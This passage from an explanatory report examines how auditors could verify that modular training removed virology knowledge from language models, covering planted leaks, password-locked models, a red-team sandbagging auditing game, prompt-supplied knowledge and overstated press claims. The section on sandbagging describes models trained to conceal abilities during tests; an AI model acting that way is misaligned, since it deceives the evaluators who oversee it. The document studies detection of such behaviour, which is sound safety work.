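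The planted facts should go in during pretraining, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts taught by fine-tuning behave differently. The developer also has to check that the full model learned them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their models more resistant to tampering by teaching them false biology. They had a language model rewrite papers, once with subtle errors and once with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. Training on the false documents often raised scores on the hazardous-biology tests. They suspect that rewriting each document separately gave the models no coherent false picture to learn. If the full model hasn't learned the planted facts, an audit's failure to find them is little evidence of how often it misses knowledge that is there.

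A developer could also plant whole leaks by training some small models with a known amount of virology in the retained parameters and others with none, then having the auditor sort them blind. The clean models are needed because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every leak. If the auditor catches all ten of ten leaky models, we can be 95% confident that the audit catches at least 74% of leaks of that size (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74).

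With both error rates known, the developer can work out what a pass is worth. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the model leaks, and the audit passes 20% of leaky models and 90% of clean ones. After a pass, the chance of a leak is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 9%

If the audit passes 60% of leaky models, the chance after a pass is 22%, hardly lower than before.

### Models built to hide what they can do

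The closest existing experiments plant abilities rather than facts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew the ability was there because the models performed well with the password, so they could measure how well other methods recovered it without the password.

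Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked didn't help much. Poor demonstrations recovered less, which matters if the auditor doesn't know enough virology to write good ones.

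Password-locked models are probably an easy case. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such a model can follow one simple rule, which a little fine-tuning may be enough to override. Leaked virology knowledge may not depend on a single rule, so an auditor may have to recover it piece by piece. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. An auditor who tries the test only on models locked by fine-tuning could therefore overestimate how well it finds hidden abilities.

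*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding an opponent. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed an ability during a test. A blue team had to distinguish these from the three benign models. Unlike in the blinded game that Marks and colleagues ran earlier in 2025, the red team could also build benign models designed to cause false alarms, for instance by overusing double negatives.

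The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three benign models as sandbaggers. It then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, and got two right. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but fine-tuning sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

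Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The game was also harder than most module audits would be, because the red team had trained its models to deceive. An honest developer who deletes a module isn't training it to deceive, although they note that shallow unlearning could cause sandbagging by accident. A module auditor may also have a better model for comparison. The blue team had only a weaker model that it knew to be benign, whereas a module auditor could use a filtered model to estimate how much improvement to expect from fine-tuning alone.

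### Knowledge from the prompt, or from reasoning

A model can also use knowledge that its weights don't hold. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues discuss exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never trained on the chosen data. They argue that even this can't control what the model does, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt and the model will behave as if it had known it. They conclude that developers would still have to filter content. Deleting a module can at best match exact unlearning, so the same argument applies.

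O'Brien and colleagues' results support this for simple cases. Their filtered models answered questions about biology abstracts well when the abstract was in the prompt. The researchers designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it, so the models' success shows that they could find an answer in a short passage, but not that they could combine dozens of papers into a working plan.

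A second defence, circuit breaking, trains adapters to disrupt a model's activations on hazardous text, so the model handles such text badly even when a user supplies it. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted questions that came with abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract, and anyone who downloads the weights can do both.

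O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right documents can also read them, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up facts, but it is less convincing when the model understands the documents better than the attacker does.

They also see a use for this ability in models that stay on a company's servers. The company could give trusted users a model connected to a database of hazardous documents and give everyone else the same model without the database. This would serve some of the purpose of a module, and it's much easier to check who can open a database than what a set of weights contains.

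A capable model might also infer missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. In the LessWrong version of their post on GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues consider whether the method stays useful once models can do this or can keep learning after release. They answer that data filtering faces the same question and that both methods remain useful. If someone feeds a closed model large amounts of virology, the developer can watch for it and step in. Supplying millions of tokens of virology also takes an attacker more resources than using a model that already has that knowledge.

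The argument from monitoring doesn't apply to published weights, because nobody monitors their use. The argument from cost still applies, but it gets weaker as long documents become cheaper for models to read. Separately, an audit covers only the weights as they were on the day of the test, so a model that keeps updating its weights after release could learn virology the following week.

Comparing the ablated model with a filtered one can't detect any of this, since the filtered model can also read and reason. What a model draws from supplied documents also doesn't count as hidden knowledge under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, in which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the capability, such as one containing a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. A model that lacks the knowledge can therefore pass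 an audit for absence and still be dangerous when used by someone with the right papers. To measure that danger, the auditor would give everyone in a study the documents, give only some of them the ablated model, and compare how far each group gets.

### Models too large for a filtered comparison

Nearly every test in a module audit relies on a filtered model. Making one for a frontier model would require a second full pretraining run, which GRAM is designed to avoid. A developer who plans to publish only the version with every module removed would need just one filtered model, but that would still roughly double the cost of pretraining.

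The practical alternative is to make the comparison on smaller models trained with the same data and labels, and then extrapolate. Roland and colleagues say they haven't verified that GRAM's close match with filtering at 5 billion parameters holds at frontier scale. Shilov and colleagues are more cautious about SGTM, calling their results a proof of concept. They also note that their networks were simpler than modern mixture-of-experts models, and that biology probably made up a larger share of their training text (about 4%) than dangerous material would in practice.

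Adapters don't have this problem, because the frozen base is itself a filtered model.

The models companies release differ from the ones in these experiments in training as well as size. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and often use human feedback to adjust its answers. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation, and they list how to instruction-tune a GRAM model as an open question. The training examples might include virology, and the developer would have to decide which parameters may learn from them and whether the module should be on during this training. The results for REX after fine-tuning show how much it can matter whether the module is on. The final weights therefore need their own audit, even if the pretrained model has passed one.

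### What training records could add

Someone outside the company can usually test the model but can't see which documents it trained on, how the classifier labelled them, or which parameters each batch updated. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they judged the result.

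With those records, an auditor could look for virology documents that the labels missed and write questions about them. That would help with the coverage problem, because the questions would target the most likely leaks.

Reading documents at random wouldn't find the virology documents left in the general text. The 800-million-parameter GRAM model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens of labelled virology. If an auditor reads 300 random documents from the general text and finds no virology, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of documents that contain it. If all documents are the same length, those documents could total 160 million tokens, four times the labelled amount. To show that the general text holds less than a hundredth of the labelled amount, the auditor would have to read about 120,000 documents and find no virology. It would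 be better to search for virology terms, or to run a second classifier and read the documents it ranks highest.

With records, the auditor could also roughly estimate the leak. Suppose the search finds 2 million tokens of unlabelled virology. Shilov and colleagues measured a leakage of at most 0.02 for their 64-million-parameter model with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. At 0.02, the retained parameters would have learned as much as an ordinary model learns from 40,000 tokens, or about five papers of 8,000 tokens each. The ratio comes from children's stories in Spanish, so the true figure for virology could be quite different, but the auditor could at least distinguish a leak of a few papers from one of thousands.

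The auditor would need a reason to trust the records. They could take a saved copy of the model from partway through training, rerun a short stretch of training from there on the logged batches, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A close match would be good evidence that the log is accurate for that stretch. The auditor would choose the stretch, so the developer couldn't pass by keeping accurate records for only one section.

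Even complete and honest records show only what the model was exposed to. Finding out what it learned, including anything it inferred from permitted text, requires testing the model. A list of every virology document the labels missed would itself be sensitive, so a developer would probably share it only with an auditor it trusts.

### Public claims about release

By the summer of 2026, modular training had entered the debate over whether companies should publish powerful models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The debut of Kimi K3 had prompted the letter. This Chinese open model approached the performance of the leading US models at a fraction of the cost.

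Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and he proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He added that "there may be promising methods" for making them safer, including the research by AE Studio and Anthropic. He thus endorsed the research cautiously and left the decision to the kind of audit whose limits this section describes.

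Anthropic's article on GRAM calls the results preliminary, and Anthropic isn't sure that it will ever use the method in its production models. The main text simplifies one point that matters to an auditor. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, half of the virology batches updated the general-purpose weights, but the text describes those weights as frozen while the model learns from virology data.

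A press release from AE Studio (2026), dated 6 August, goes further. It presents Amodei as having cited the work as "one of the promising methods", without his "may be", although it quotes his full sentence lower down. Its claims about the results are also broader than the experiments behind them:

| AE Studio's claim | What Roland and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| One model matched several separately trained models at every scale. | They trained the full set of five filtered models at 26 million and 800 million parameters. The comparison across sizes used one filtered configuration, with a single run each at 2 and 5 billion. |
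| Everything else the model can do stays intact. | They measured how well it predicted general text and the domains it kept, but not how well it did real tasks. |
| "The released model behaved as if it never learned that information." | With modules off, research models predicted text from the removed domains about as well as filtered models did. |
| This held when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. | They fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per domain, and expect partial recovery with much more data or compute. |

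The word "behaved" in the third claim is well chosen because it describes outputs. But "released" suggests a finished product, and these models had no instruction tuning. In the same release, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says that nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing knowledge its weights don't hold. That is true of stored knowledge, but the audit has to establish whether the weights hold it, and the GRAM experiments tested this only through loss.
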